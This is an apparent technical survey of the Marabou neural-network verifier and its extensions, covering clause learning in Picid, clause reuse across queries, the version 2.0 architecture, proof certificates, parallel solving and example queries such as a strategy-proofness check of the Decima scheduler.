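NeuralSAT, a verifier by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, runs CDCL over the phases and checks them with bound propagation. This is much faster than solving a linear program, but it passes bounds through every fixed ReLU on the way to the output. Its result therefore tends to depend on all of the fixed ReLUs, which makes it hard to identify a few that explain the failure.

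*PICID* presents Picid, a tool that joins Marabou to the SAT solver CaDiCaL. CaDiCaL manages decisions, clauses and jumps, and works only with the ReLUs' phases. Marabou handles the equations and bounds. It reports any phases it has deduced, and when a branch fails it returns a clause taken from the Farkas certificate, without further solver calls. To choose the next split, Picid combines Marabou's own rules with VSIDS, a SAT-solving rule that prioritises variables involved in recent conflicts. For an unsat query, it merges the certificates and the SAT solver's reasoning into one proof in Alethe, a standard format for SMT proofs.

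The table shows how many queries each version solved, with sat answers before the slash and unsat answers after it. The baseline is the version of Marabou that produces proofs. The time limit was 90 minutes for ACAS Xu and the digit classifiers, and 30 minutes for the others.

| Benchmark | Queries | Marabou, 1 core | Picid, 1 core | Picid, 16 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 40 / 84 | 41 / 98 | 45 / 109 |
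| Control-system certificates (CERSYVE) | 20 | 10 / 8 | 9 / 9 | 9 / 10 |
| Text classifiers (SAFENLP) | 1,080 | 576 / 204 | 626 / 249 | 635 / 267 |
| Digit classifiers (MNIST_FC) | 540 | 37 / 166 | 30 / 212 | 63 / 200 |
| Total | 1,820 | 663 / 462 | 706 / 568 | 752 / 586 |

On one core, Picid solved 23% more unsat queries than Marabou and 6% more sat queries. On the unsat queries that all versions solved, it was 2.5 to 6 times faster on average. On sat queries, it ranged from four times faster to almost twice as slow, and did worst on the digit classifiers. One would expect a smaller gain on sat queries, since a clause can only rule out phases that contain no solution.

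Carcara, an independent proof checker, accepted 510 of the 514 single-core proofs that it finished checking, or 99.2%. *PICID* claims more than 99.9% in its text, but its own table does not support that figure. Of the other four proofs, one was invalid and three had gaps where Picid had marked a certificate as unreliable. All but one came from the control-system benchmark. One of Picid's nine unsat answers in the table for that benchmark is wrong, because Marabou had found a violation for the same query. The gaps in the proof of that answer marked the parts of the search where the mistake could lie.

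### Reusing clauses in the next query

Many tasks require a series of similar queries on the same network, and a solver normally starts each one from scratch. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) let Marabou carry clauses over from one query to the next, provided the new query refines the old one. This means that both queries concern the same network and the old query allows every input and output that the new one allows. Any solution of the new query is then also a solution of the old one, with the same phases, so a combination of phases that was impossible before is still impossible.

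On the small network, v31 ≥ 0.5 implies that v21 and v22 are not both active. This still holds if the query raises the bound to v31 ≥ 0.7, or limits x to values between 0 and 1. It does not hold if the query lowers the bound to v31 ≥ 0, because x = 0 is then a solution consistent with both ReLUs being active.

Elsaleh and colleagues ran experiments on three tasks. In the table, a "use" means that an inherited clause closed a branch or fixed a phase. All figures are averages except the numbers of cases and solved cases.

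| Task | Cases | Without reuse | With reuse | Clauses recorded | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest safe distance around an image (digits) | 1,000 | 160 solved, 315.6 s | 185 solved, 233.5 s | 107.4 | 8.2 |
| Splitting the input region (spacecraft docking) | 491 | 489 solved, 84.1 s | 491 solved, 43.9 s | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Smallest set of pixels that fixes a decision (traffic signs) | 70 | 848.5 pixels | 844.2 pixels | 92.1 | 2.3 |

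The first task is a binary search for the distance at which a network stops being robust, and reusing clauses made it 1.35 times faster. After an unsat answer, the search moves to larger distances. Queries at those distances are not refinements of the unsat query, so the search cannot reuse clauses from that query. It reuses only clauses from queries that ended in sat or timed out.

Splitting the input region fits the condition better. When a query times out, the procedure cuts its region in half, and each half is a refinement of the query, so the solver can reuse everything it has learned so far. This reuse made verification 1.92 times faster. But it happened fewer than two times per task, which seems too few to nearly halve the running time unless each use closes a large subtree. The new version of Marabou can also keep the encoded network in memory between queries, and if the baseline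 could not, some of the gain comes from that.

The third task has no speed-up figure because the procedure runs until its time limit and returns the smallest set found by then. Reuse made the final sets only 0.5% smaller, but after about the first 20 seconds, runs with reuse tended to reach a given size sooner. Only 70 of the 1,000 images produced any reusable clauses, and the averages cover only those 70.

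Each of these clauses lists every decision on the failed branch. They have some effect because each new query starts a new search tree, but their length probably explains why 107 clauses were used only eight times in total.

### Does learning pay as it does in SAT solving?

Clause learning made much larger SAT problems solvable, but its value for verifying networks is less settled. *DeepCDCL* (2024), which presents another verifier of this kind, says conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) "has not been well suited for neural network verification" so far.

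Learning from failed branches probably helps less here than in SAT solving. A constraint in a typical SAT problem involves only a few variables, so a failure often has a small cause. In a fully connected network, each neuron depends on every neuron in the layer before it, so a contradiction may combine small contributions from dozens of phases. Bound tightening also finds some of the same implications that learned clauses would. On the small network, a solver that tightens bounds after each split makes v22 inactive as soon as v21 is active, without needing a clause. Verifiers also have far fewer failures to learn from, because each search state may require solving a linear program. In Reluplex's ACAS Xu experiments, a split usually took a few tenths of a second.

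Checking a clause also takes almost no time compared with solving a linear program, so a clause is worth recording even if it closes only one large subtree.

Picid's speed-up over Marabou on unsat queries is the strongest evidence that learning helps, but Picid, unlike Marabou, also has a new rule for choosing splits and discards lemmas that its proofs do not need. Discarding lemmas can by itself increase the number of queries solved. In the proof-minimisation experiments, which involved no clause learning, tracing dependencies raised the number of solved unsat queries on ACAS Xu from 82 to 107, because 57 of the 180 queries had previously run out of memory. Picid's gain on the same benchmark was smaller, from 84 to 98, although the memory and time limits differed.

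However, smaller proofs cannot explain the difference in speed. On ACAS Xu queries that every version solved, tracing dependencies made verification 13% slower on average, while Picid was 2.5 times faster than its baseline on unsat queries. The gain must come largely from the clauses, the new splitting rule, or both. Running Picid with the same splitting rule but without clause learning would separate their effects.

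Technical problems prevented Picid's developers from generating and checking NeuralSAT's proofs, so they could not compare the two solvers directly. They expect NeuralSAT to be faster but its proofs to be much less detailed. When Picid runs on 16 cores, its workers do not yet share the clauses they learn, so several may refute the same combination of phases.

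## How did Marabou grow from the Reluplex prototype, and how is it built?

Marabou began in 2019 as a from-scratch rewrite of Reluplex. Its developers revised it heavily over the next five years, and Wu and colleagues described the result, version 2.0, in 2024. Picid and the clause-reusing solver of Elsaleh and colleagues both extend Marabou.

### The 2019 rewrite

The Reluplex prototype used a modified version of GLPK to solve its linear constraints. Translating queries into GLPK's form and reading the results back took so much time that it limited the speed of the whole program. GLPK was also poorly suited to ReLUs, because a standard simplex solver tends to leave variables at their upper or lower bounds, while a ReLU repair often needs a value in between, such as the 0.5 that Update_b gave v21b in the worked example. Bound tightening also depends on the solver's current rows, which are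 hard to access in an external program.

Marabou therefore got its own simplex core, which uses the revised simplex method. This method keeps the equations in matrix form instead of rewriting every row of the tableau at each pivot.

The rewrite also turned ReLU into one case of a general type of constraint. Programmers can add any piecewise-linear function by supplying four routines:

- A test of whether the current values satisfy the constraint.
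- A list of possible repairs. If a ReLU has input −5 and output 3, the repairs are to set the input to 3 or the output to 0.
- A list of cases for splitting. For y = max(x1, x2), the cases are y = x1 with x1 ≥ x2, and y = x2 with x2 ≥ x1.
- Any tighter bounds that follow from the current ones. If a ReLU's input is at most 5 and its output at most 7, the output is also at most 5.

The main loop calls these routines the same way for every function. In 2019 Marabou had them only for ReLU and max, but version 2.0 supports more than ten types of non-linear constraint, including some smooth functions that need separate treatment.

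Reluplex was only a prototype. Marabou, the 2019 program that grew from it, accepted networks from text files and from TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, and let users build queries in Python or C++. Its developers also added symbolic bound propagation and a mode that divides a query among several processors.

On 180 ACAS Xu queries, with four cores and a one-hour limit, Marabou was generally faster than Planet but not faster than ReluVal, a verifier based on symbolic bound propagation. The developers concluded that Marabou needed more analysis of the network as a whole. They also acknowledged that they had hardly used the flexibility of their new simplex core, because the solver still handled linear constraints and ReLUs in largely separate steps. Version 2.0 addresses both points with its seven network-level analyses and DeepSoI, which reduces the ReLU errors while keeping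 the linear constraints satisfied.

### One query through version 2.0

Version 2.0 passes a query through five parts. The middle three belong to a component called the engine.

| Part | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Front end | A network and a property, from files or code | An input query: variables, bounds, linear and non-linear constraints |
| Preprocessor | The input query | A simpler query with tighter bounds, or unsat |
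| Network-level reasoner | The network's layers and the current bounds | Tighter bounds |
| SMT solver | The simplified query and its bounds | Sat with a value for each variable, or unsat |
| Simplex engine or external LP solver | Equations, current bounds and a linear cost | Values that minimise the cost, or the finding that no values exist |

Suppose a user asks whether the small network that computes |x| can output at least 0.5 for inputs from −1 to 1. The front end numbers the six variables from 0 to 5 and stores the three equations, the two ReLU constraints and the bounds.

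The preprocessor adds the variables d21 = v21f − v21b and d22 = v22f − v22b, one for each ReLU. It then repeatedly propagates bounds through all the constraints, which limits both ReLU outputs to between 0 and 1. If this fixes a ReLU's phase, the preprocessor removes that ReLU from its list. It also merges variables that are always equal, here v11 and v21b, and eliminates any that can have only one value. These changes renumber the variables, so the preprocessor keeps a map from the old numbers to the new ones.

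Repeated propagation can take many rounds. For example, the earlier network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x, which is always 0, and a query might ask whether its output can be at least 0.25 for x between −1 and 1. Since x equals the first ReLU minus the second minus the output, x is at most 1 − 0 − 0.25 = 0.75. The first ReLU is then also at most 0.75, so x is at most 0.5, and so on. After nine rounds the upper bound of x is −1.25, below its lower bound of −1, so the query is unsat without any search. Each round lowers the bound only by the required output, so a query requiring an output of at least 0.01 would take about 200 rounds. Wu and colleagues say that propagation could become a bottleneck in the first version of Marabou, and that a better data structure has made it about 60 times faster.

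For the |x| query, propagation finds no contradiction, so the network-level reasoner runs next. It represents the network as a graph of layers. Each layer has its weights, a list of the layers that feed into it, and a table linking its neurons to the query's variables. The reasoner's default analysis, DeepPoly, lowers the upper bound of v31 from 2 to 1.

The SMT solver now searches for a solution. DeepSoI gives the simplex engine a linear function to minimise, changes the function if its minimum is above zero, and reaches zero at x = 0.5. If DeepSoI had failed, the SMT solver would have split a ReLU and sent the new bounds back to the network-level reasoner. Marabou then uses the preprocessor's map to recover values for the original six variables and returns sat with the input 0.5.

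Letting Gurobi minimise these cost functions partly reverses the 2019 decision to stop using an external solver. DeepSoI makes this practical because it only needs to minimise a linear function under linear constraints, which general solvers are built to do. Gurobi can also run the whole search, after Marabou preprocesses the query, tightens its bounds and encodes what remains as a MILP. Wu and colleagues added this mode because Gurobi and Marabou's own search often do well on different queries.

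Two other modules build on the engine. One runs several copies in parallel, and the other refines approximations of functions that aren't piecewise linear, such as the sigmoid.

### Splits that only change bounds

The variables d21 and d22 speed up case splits. Making a ReLU active requires vf = vb, and early versions of Marabou added this equation to the tableau when they split. Adding an equation requires the solver to recompute the tableau from scratch. The solver also had to save the whole tableau before each split so that it could restore the saved copy when the branch failed.

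Version 2.0 instead includes the equation d = vf − vb from the start. To choose a phase, the solver lowers only one upper bound to 0, either that of d (active) or that of vf (inactive). The sign of vb then follows, because neither d nor vf can be negative.

The split doesn't change the equations, so simplex can continue from its current rows and values. Suppose v21b = 0 and v21f = 0.5, which makes d21 equal to 0.5. If the solver then makes v21 active, d21 is above its new upper bound of 0, and simplex repairs that violation with its usual pivots and updates.

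The method also works for other piecewise-linear functions. For y = max(x1, x2), the preprocessor adds the variables a1 = y − x1 and a2 = y − x2, both at least 0. Lowering the upper bound of a1 to 0 makes x1 the maximum, and doing the same for a2 makes x2 the maximum.

The disadvantage is a larger tableau. Every ReLU adds a variable and a row, even if the search never splits it, so an ACAS Xu network can need 300 extra rows. Under the old method, a branch with 30 active splits would have needed only 30. The new method is still faster overall, because the extra rows are added only once, while the old method recomputed the tableau many times during a search. Wu and colleagues report that avoiding new equations cut the simplex engine's run time by more than half. They don't describe the tests behind this figure or the 60-fold one for preprocessing.

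### Restoring the solver's state

After a branch fails, the solver has to undo everything that depended on the split, including the changed bound, all the bounds deduced from it, and every phase that those bounds fixed. Version 2.0 keeps this information in context-dependent data structures, an idea from the SMT solver CVC4.

Each structure has a context level, which goes up by one when the solver splits and down by one when it undoes a split. If a value changes at one level, the structure restores the old value when the search returns to the level below. The solver therefore doesn't need separate code to undo each kind of deduction.

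The table shows the bounds on the |x| network as the solver splits v21, explores the active phase, backtracks and then tries the inactive phase. The output must again be at least 0.5.

| | Before the split | v21 active | After returning | v21 inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context level | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Upper bound of d21 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Upper bound of v21f | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Range of the input v11 | −1 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −1 to −0.5 |
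| Phase of v22 | unfixed | inactive | unfixed | active |

In each branch, the solver directly changes only one bound, from which it deduces the input range and the phase of v22. It restores all three to their earlier values when it returns to level 0.

The solver does not need to restore the tableau when it backtracks. Pivots rewrite the equations into equivalent ones, so the rows simplex reaches in one branch are also correct in the next. The two changes therefore work well together, because once a split consists only of bounds, the solver has to restore little besides bounds and phases.

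Context levels also prepared Marabou for clause learning, in which the search may jump back over several splits. In 2024, Wu and colleagues called them a milestone towards that goal. *PICID* describes similar structures, modelled on those of Marabou and of CVC4's successor cvc5, that keep Marabou's data synchronized with the SAT solver when it backtracks.

### How much faster version 2.0 is

Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version that supported only ReLU and max constraints and used symbolic bound propagation. The 745 queries came from four applications: infinite loops in robot navigation, haze on images of traffic signs, activation patterns in ACAS Xu networks, and explanations of a digit classifier's decisions. Each run had one core, 8 GB of memory and one hour of processor time. Version 2.0 used its own simplex engine instead of Gurobi.

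Version 2.0 was at least twice as fast on 428 queries (57%) and at least ten times as fast on 263 (35%). Median peak memory fell from 604 MB to 57 MB.

Results on individual navigation queries vary widely. The early version ran out of time on five unsat queries about one robot controller, and version 2.0 solved each of them in 6 to 14 minutes. The solving time for one sat query fell from 1,763 seconds to half a second, but for another it rose from 0.2 seconds to 25.5. Luck matters more on sat queries, because either version may find a solution early.

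DeepSoI, DeepPoly, faster preprocessing and the new way of splitting could each account for much of the speed-up, but the comparison only measures all the changes together. The drop in memory use is easier to explain, since version 2.0 no longer stores a copy of the tableau for each split.

### Certificates and their checker

When Marabou returns unsat, it can combine the Farkas certificates of the failed branches into one certificate for the whole query, a tree with one node for each search state. Each leaf contains the weights for its contradiction, and any node may contain lemmas that hold in all the states below it. The solver builds the tree during the search, and a checker then verifies every lemma and leaf.

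Marabou produced certificates for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu queries, and many of the others are satisfiable and so don't need one. The proof minimisation method of Isac and colleagues also reduces checking time by 30% to 88%.

The original checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could contain mistakes of its own. In 2025, *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, presented a checker that uses exact arithmetic and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so the proof applies to the same program that runs. The theorem is that if the checker accepts a certificate, the constraints at the root of the tree have no solution.

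This guarantee starts from the constraints at the root, so it doesn't cover mistakes in translating a network file into those constraints. On two benchmarks, the Imandra checker took on average between 4.56 and 4.76 times as long as the original verification and checking. *PICID* adds that the Imandra checker doesn't support basic optimisations used by verifiers, which limits it to small networks. This is one reason Picid writes its proofs in Alethe, a format that several existing checkers can read.

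Producing proofs also limits what Marabou can do. In version 2.0, proof production covered six of the twelve types of non-linear constraint, including ReLU and max but not sigmoid or softmax. It didn't work with parallel solving, and Isac's tutorial of July 2026 still lists proofs as unavailable when Marabou splits a query among several workers. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues note that proof-producing verifiers do not support reasoning by abstraction, which many tools need for larger networks, and propose a framework to add it.

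### The project in 2026

Marabou is still used and developed, but most new work has appeared in research extensions rather than new releases. In November 2025, the current *Marabou* page on the Python Package Index offered only version 2.0.0, with ready-made packages for Linux and macOS. These supported Python 3.8 to 3.11, although Python 3.12 had been available for two years. The project no longer supports Windows. The page recommends Gurobi for the best performance, but using it requires compiling Marabou from source and getting a Gurobi licence, which is free for academics.

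Isac's July tutorial teaches the same package and warns that the documentation of its Python interface is out of date. He gave another Marabou tutorial on 15 September 2026 in Graz, Austria, before the main programme of the 26th Conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design. The conference proceedings (Dutertre and Könighofer, 2026) list four papers on neural network verification. Two of them, the one on Picid and the one by Elsaleh and colleagues, extend Marabou.

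These two papers correspond to plans that Wu and colleagues announced in 2024, when they were building clause learning into Marabou's SMT solver. Picid now provides clause learning, but it is a separate tool that supports only ReLU networks. *PICID* uses the name "Marabou" for the older solver it compares Picid against, so someone who installs the standard package should not expect the speed-ups measured for Picid.

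Wu and colleagues also planned incremental solving, in which a user adds or removes constraints and solves the query again without starting over. Elsaleh and colleagues' clause reuse provides part of this, since it helps when the user adds constraints but not, in general, when the user removes them.

The third plan was to run the network-level reasoner on graphics processors (GPUs), which can propagate bounds through many neurons at once. Neither the package page nor the July tutorial lists GPU support, and the Picid experiments ran on ordinary processors. To apply more hardware to a hard query, Marabou's users still have to add processor cores.

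## How does Marabou divide one query into many?

Marabou can divide a query into smaller ones, called sub-queries, and solve them on different processor cores. It can also run the whole query on every core with different random choices. Dividing a query can save time even on a single core, and Marabou has supported it since the first version in 2019.

### Divide-and-conquer in 2019

The first version's divide-and-conquer mode splits the input region, which is the set of inputs that the query allows. It keeps a queue of sub-queries, each with a time limit. At the start, the queue contains only the original query. Marabou then repeats these steps:

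- Take a sub-query from the queue and try to solve it within its time limit.
- If the answer is sat, stop and return sat for the original query.
- If the answer is unsat, discard the sub-query. If no sub-queries remain, return unsat.
- If the time runs out, split the sub-query's input region into k parts, multiply the time limit by m, and add the k new sub-queries to the queue.

In their tests, the developers set the first time limit to 5 seconds, k to 4 and m to 1.5. Marabou never divides a query that finishes within 5 seconds. It splits any other query into four sub-queries with 7.5 seconds each, and each one that times out is split into four more with 11.25 seconds each.

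Dividing a query can help even on one core because a smaller input region gives tighter bounds. For example, interval arithmetic alone could not rule out an output of 1.5 from the small |x| network for x between −1 and 1. If Marabou halves the region, x lies between 0 and 1 in one half, so the first ReLU is active, the second is inactive, and the output is at most 1. In the other half, the ReLUs swap roles and the output is again at most 1. Bound propagation therefore rules out 1.5 in both halves without any search. The developers found that solving all the sub-queries often took less time in total than solving the original query.

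### Split-and-conquer

In a 2020 paper on parallel solving, Wu and colleagues generalized this mode into an algorithm called split-and-conquer. It first divides the query into N0 parts so that every core has work from the start. Each core runs a copy of the solver, called a worker, which takes a sub-query from the queue whenever it is idle. If a sub-query times out, the algorithm divides it into N parts and multiplies the time limit by a factor F. It can divide queries by fixing ReLU phases instead of splitting input ranges.

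The answers are correct if the underlying solver is correct and every division is exhaustive, so that each solution of a query belongs to at least one of its parts. Any solution of a part then also solves the original query, and if no part has a solution, neither does the original.

The growing time limits ensure that the process ends. Every sub-query concerns the same network, so there is some fixed time, possibly extremely long, within which the solver could finish any of them. If F is greater than 1, the limits eventually exceed that time, and after that no sub-query can time out. With a constant limit, input splitting might never end, because a range of real numbers can always be halved again.

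Each time-out wastes the work done on that sub-query, but Wu and colleagues show that time-outs are a limited share of all solver calls. On an unsat query, the algorithm starts with N0 calls, and each time-out adds N more. If t calls time out, their share of the total is

- t/(N0 + N · t) < 1/N

With N = 4, fewer than a quarter of the calls time out. The share of time wasted can be much larger, because a call that times out uses its full time limit. If one call times out after 10 seconds and its four parts take one second each, the failed call is one of five but takes 10 of the 14 seconds. The clause reuse of Elsaleh and colleagues can recover some of this work.

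Standard Marabou cannot produce proofs in this mode, but Picid can. According to *PICID*, each sub-query gets its own SAT solver and its own part of the proof. Once every sub-query is found to be unsat, one worker adds the final steps that combine the parts into a proof for the original query. The workers skip further preprocessing, so each Boolean variable stands for the same ReLU in every part.

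### A short run

The following run uses invented settings and times. Two workers solve a query in which one input, x, ranges from 0 to 8. The first time limit is 10 seconds, each division produces two halves, and each time-out multiplies the limit by 1.5.

| Sub-query | Range of x | Limit | Start | End | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 4 | 10 s | 0 s | 4 s | unsat |
| B | 4 to 8 | 10 s | 0 s | 10 s | time-out, divided into B1 and B2 |
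| B1 | 4 to 6 | 15 s | 10 s | 16 s | unsat |
| B2 | 6 to 8 | 15 s | 10 s | 25 s | time-out, divided into B3 and B4 |
| B3 | 6 to 7 | 22.5 s | 25 s | 28 s | stopped unfinished |
| B4 | 7 to 8 | 22.5 s | 25 s | 28 s | sat, at x = 7.4 |

The run ends after 28 seconds, when B4 is found to be sat. The other worker abandons B3, because a second violation would not change the answer. If B4 had been unsat, the run would have continued until B3 was solved.

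One worker was idle from second 4 to second 10 and again from second 16 to second 25 because the divisions were uneven. In an example from Wu and colleagues, one split produces parts that take 10 and 300 seconds, and another produces parts that take 150 and 160 seconds. The total work is the same, but two workers take 300 seconds to finish the first split and 160 seconds to finish the second.

### Splitting inputs or fixing ReLUs

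Input splitting cuts the range of one input in half, usually the one with the widest range. The 2019 version instead ran the network on many sample inputs to decide where to cut, which took considerable extra time. Both rules worked reasonably well on networks with few inputs.

Neither rule works well on images. Halving each of d inputs once produces 2^d parts, which is 32 for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network but about 10^236 for the 784 pixels of a 28 by 28 image. In practice the solver halves only one input at a time, which has little effect when there are hundreds of others. Suppose all inputs have equally wide ranges and a first-layer neuron gives them weights of equal size. Halving one of five inputs then narrows the range of the neuron's weighted sum by 10%, compared with 0.06% for one of 784. Such a small reduction will rarely fix a ReLU, so each half is almost as hard as the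 original query.

ReLU splitting instead uses an ordinary case split, which fixes at least one ReLU in each part, however many inputs the network has. Wu and colleagues use layer order and polarity to choose which ReLU to split.

Version 2.0 of Marabou includes both methods. By default, it splits inputs only if the network has at most ten of them, according to the version 2.0 paper by Wu and colleagues. Halving the range of each of ten inputs once would give 1,024 parts.

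### How much the extra cores helped

The 2019 tests measured average running time on the ACAS Xu properties as the number of cores increased. With 64 cores, Marabou became faster on average than ReluVal, and both programs could solve all the queries within two hours, except for a few on which ReluVal crashed.

In 2020, Wu and colleagues compared the two ways of dividing on the same 680 queries they used to test polarity, with a one-hour limit per query. The table shows how many queries Marabou solved on one core without dividing, and on eight cores with each method.

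| Networks | Inputs | Queries | Undivided, 1 core | Input splitting, 8 cores | ReLU splitting, 8 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 180 | 141 | 175 | 170 |
| Aircraft position on a taxiway | 128 or 2,048 | 200 | 175 | 144 | 181 |
| Digits | 784 | 300 | 151 | 97 | 203 |
| Total | | 680 | 467 | 416 | 554 |

Input splitting was slightly better on ACAS Xu, but on the image networks it solved fewer queries with eight cores than undivided Marabou did with one. The single core could search for a full hour without interruption, while input splitting repeatedly discarded its progress and restarted on sub-queries that were hardly any easier.

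All three versions solved all 45 queries for two ACAS Xu properties, so their times on these properties are directly comparable. For the property about an intruder ahead and closing, input splitting cut the total time on the 42 unsat queries from 18,254 to 4,900 seconds, making it 3.7 times faster. For the property about an intruder ahead and moving away, it was 4.6 times faster. Eight cores thus gave about half of the ideal eightfold speed-up.

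On sat queries, the speedup can exceed the number of cores, because one worker may happen to start in a part where a violation is easy to find. The undivided version and ReLU splitting each found 34 violations in the taxiway networks, but the undivided version took 4,591 seconds in total and ReLU splitting took 433. If these were the same 34 queries, ReLU splitting was more than ten times faster on eight cores.

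How a solver divides a query only partly determines its speed, as a comparison with Neurify, the successor to ReluVal, shows. Both tools split the input region on ACAS Xu and ran on eight cores. For the property that limits the clear-of-conflict score, Neurify proved all 45 queries in a total of 558 seconds, while Marabou with input splitting proved 42 in 37,125 seconds. Neurify divides the region rapidly and relies on symbolic bounds to refute the parts, whereas Marabou searches each part for longer before dividing it again. Marabou did better on the image networks. Overall, it solved 574 of the 680 queries, compared with 533 for Neurify, using ReLU splitting on the image networks, input splitting on ACAS Xu, and both polarity and iterative propagation.

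Wu and colleagues also tested how the method scales on up to 1,000 workers, using Amazon's Lambda cloud service. They chose five of the hardest unsat ACAS Xu queries that Marabou could solve in under two hours on four cores, and used input splitting with an initial time limit of 5 seconds. The average running time fell at a steady rate up to just over a hundred workers. The gains then levelled off, when the queries took only a few minutes.

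The time limits may explain part of this levelling off. With a first limit of 5 seconds and a factor of 1.5, a sub-query produced by six successive time-outs cannot start until 104 seconds have passed, no matter how many workers are free. The experiment covered only five queries on networks with five inputs. It did not test ReLU splitting on large numbers of workers, which Wu and colleagues left for future work.

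Even a large speed-up may let the solver finish few additional queries, because the hardest ones can take many times longer than the time limit. Picid, for example, solved only 5% more queries on 16 cores than on one.

### Portfolio mode

Version 2.0 added a second way to use several cores, called portfolio mode, in which every worker solves the whole query with a different random seed. The first worker to finish determines the answer, sat or unsat, because each runs the complete solver.

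This mode works only because DeepSoI, the local search of Wu and colleagues, makes random choices, so workers with different seeds try different phase patterns. They may also split cases differently, since the pseudo-impact scores depend on which changes the search has tried.

The benefit depends on how much the running time varies with the seed. Suppose a single run has a 20% chance of finding a violation within a minute. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 59% with four workers and 89% with ten. With 30 workers it is 99.9%, so adding more would barely raise it. On an unsat query, every worker must refute the whole search space, and the only gain comes from one of them happening to choose better splits.

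This fits the advice in Marabou's README, which suggests portfolio mode for small numbers of workers, such as fewer than 30, and split-and-conquer for many more. Portfolio mode has no time-outs and leaves no worker idle, but it never reduces the work each worker has to do. The version 2.0 paper does not test this advice, since its speed comparison used only one core per query.

Split-and-conquer's settings for the number of parts are exponents. The README's example sets both the initial and the later divisions to 4, which produces 2^4 = 16 sub-queries at the start and 16 more after each time-out. In the 2020 experiments, however, N = 4 meant four parts, which corresponds to a setting of 2.

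## Which questions can be put to Marabou?

Marabou takes a list of variables, bounds and constraints and searches for values that satisfy them all. Most of the constraints usually come from a file in ONNX, a standard format for trained networks, but Isac's tutorial shows how to start from an empty query and add variables, equations and activation functions one by one in Python. A query can therefore describe several networks, or a network that ONNX cannot store.

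### The supported constraints

Linear equations and inequalities can involve any of the variables. The Marabou 2.0 paper by Wu and colleagues lists twelve further types of constraint:

| Constraints | How Marabou handles them |
|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, max, absolute value, sign, disjunction | Exactly, with case splits |
| Rounding, clipping to a range | Exactly, with case splits |
| Sigmoid, tanh | Through a relaxation that it refines when necessary |
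| Softmax, product of two variables | Through a relaxation only |

A disjunction is an "or" between groups of linear constraints, so a single query can cover all four ways to violate the ACAS Xu "strong right" property. Rounding and clipping are useful for quantised networks, which replace floating-point arithmetic with integers to run on small devices. The machine-learning library PyTorch cannot save these networks in standard ONNX, so researchers wrote the networks' operations as Marabou constraints.

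Sigmoid and tanh are smooth curves, so no finite number of case splits makes them linear. Marabou first solves a relaxation and then checks whether the solution lies on the curve. For example, between x = 0 and x = 2, a relaxation can use the straight line between the sigmoid's endpoints as a lower limit. At x = 1 this line allows an output of 0.69, but the sigmoid gives 0.73. If the solver returns the point (1, 0.69), it can exclude that point by replacing the line with two shorter ones that meet the curve at x = 1, and then solve again. This refinement may continue for a very long time if a property holds only by a tiny margin.

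Marabou does not refine its relaxations of softmax and products, so a solution it finds to a query containing either may be spurious. It is therefore complete only for queries whose constraints are all piecewise linear.

### A query written out in full

Wu and colleagues illustrate the Python interface with this question: can a network's first output be at most half its second when its first input is at least 0.1? After loading the network, the user only has to add two constraints. The query that Marabou receives is longer because it includes the network. For a small network with two inputs between −1 and 1, two ReLUs and two outputs, it could be:

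- Bounds: 0.1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- Hidden layer: x1 + x2 − b1 = 0 and x1 − x2 − b2 = 0
- Activations: f1 = ReLU(b1) and f2 = ReLU(b2)
- Output layer: f1 + f2 − y1 = 0 and 3f2 − y2 = 0
- Question: y1 − 0.5y2 ≤ 0

The answer is sat. With x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −0.5, f1 is 0 and f2 is 1, so the outputs are 1 and 3.

Marabou treats hidden neurons like any other variables, so the user can ask about one just by adding a bound. To ask whether the same thing can happen while the second ReLU is inactive, the user adds b2 ≤ 0. Then x2 is at least as large as x1, so f1 is at least 0.2 and f2 is 0. That makes the first output at least 0.2 and the second 0, so the answer is now unsat.

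A second network adds its own equations. Suppose an engineer removes the first ReLU to make the network smaller and wants to know whether this can change the first output by 0.5 or more. The query keeps the original network and replaces the question with these constraints:

- Smaller network: x1 − x2 − c2 = 0, g2 = ReLU(c2) and g2 − z1 = 0
- Question: y1 − z1 ≥ 0.5

Both networks use the same variables x1 and x2, so they receive the same input. The answer is sat, since x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 give y1 = 2 and z1 = 1. If the question required a difference of 2.1, the answer would be unsat, because the removed ReLU never outputs more than 2. Users can also connect copies of a network in sequence to ask about an agent that acts over several steps.

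### Can a user cheat the Decima scheduler?

Decima is a graph neural network that schedules jobs on a computing cluster. Each job consists of stages, some of which must wait for others to finish. Decima passes information along the links between stages, scores every stage that is ready to run, and starts the one with the highest score.

A scheduler is strategy-proof if users cannot get their jobs scheduled earlier by misstating what those jobs need. In 2022, Wu and colleagues started from specific cluster states in which Decima had chosen another user's job. Their query allowed a dishonest user to multiply the stated duration and number of tasks of each ready stage by up to 20, as long as the average task duration did not fall, and checked whether any of that user's stages could then get the highest score.

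Wu and colleagues posed 298 such queries, with a median of 5,845 leaky ReLUs for five jobs and 10,997 for ten. They report that Decima was strategy-proof in 257 cases and not in 20, with 28 undecided. These add up to 305, so at least one of the figures is wrong. The results still show that Decima is not always strategy-proof, but not how often users could cheat in practice, because the researchers deliberately chose states in which the top two jobs had similar scores.

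A violation occurs if any of the dishonest user's ready stages wins, so the query contains an "or" with one case per stage. To avoid checking every case separately, the study combined the stages into one abstract stage whose possible values include those of every real stage. If the abstract stage cannot win, none of the real ones can. On 66 ten-job queries with at least four ready stages, this cut the total time from 33,061 to 16,028 seconds.

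The Marabou 2.0 paper lists this study as an application of Marabou and says the Python interface made it possible to encode Decima by hand. But the 2022 paper says its results came from vegas, with Gurobi completing the search. The results therefore show that the question can be written as constraints, but they don't measure how fast Marabou would answer it.

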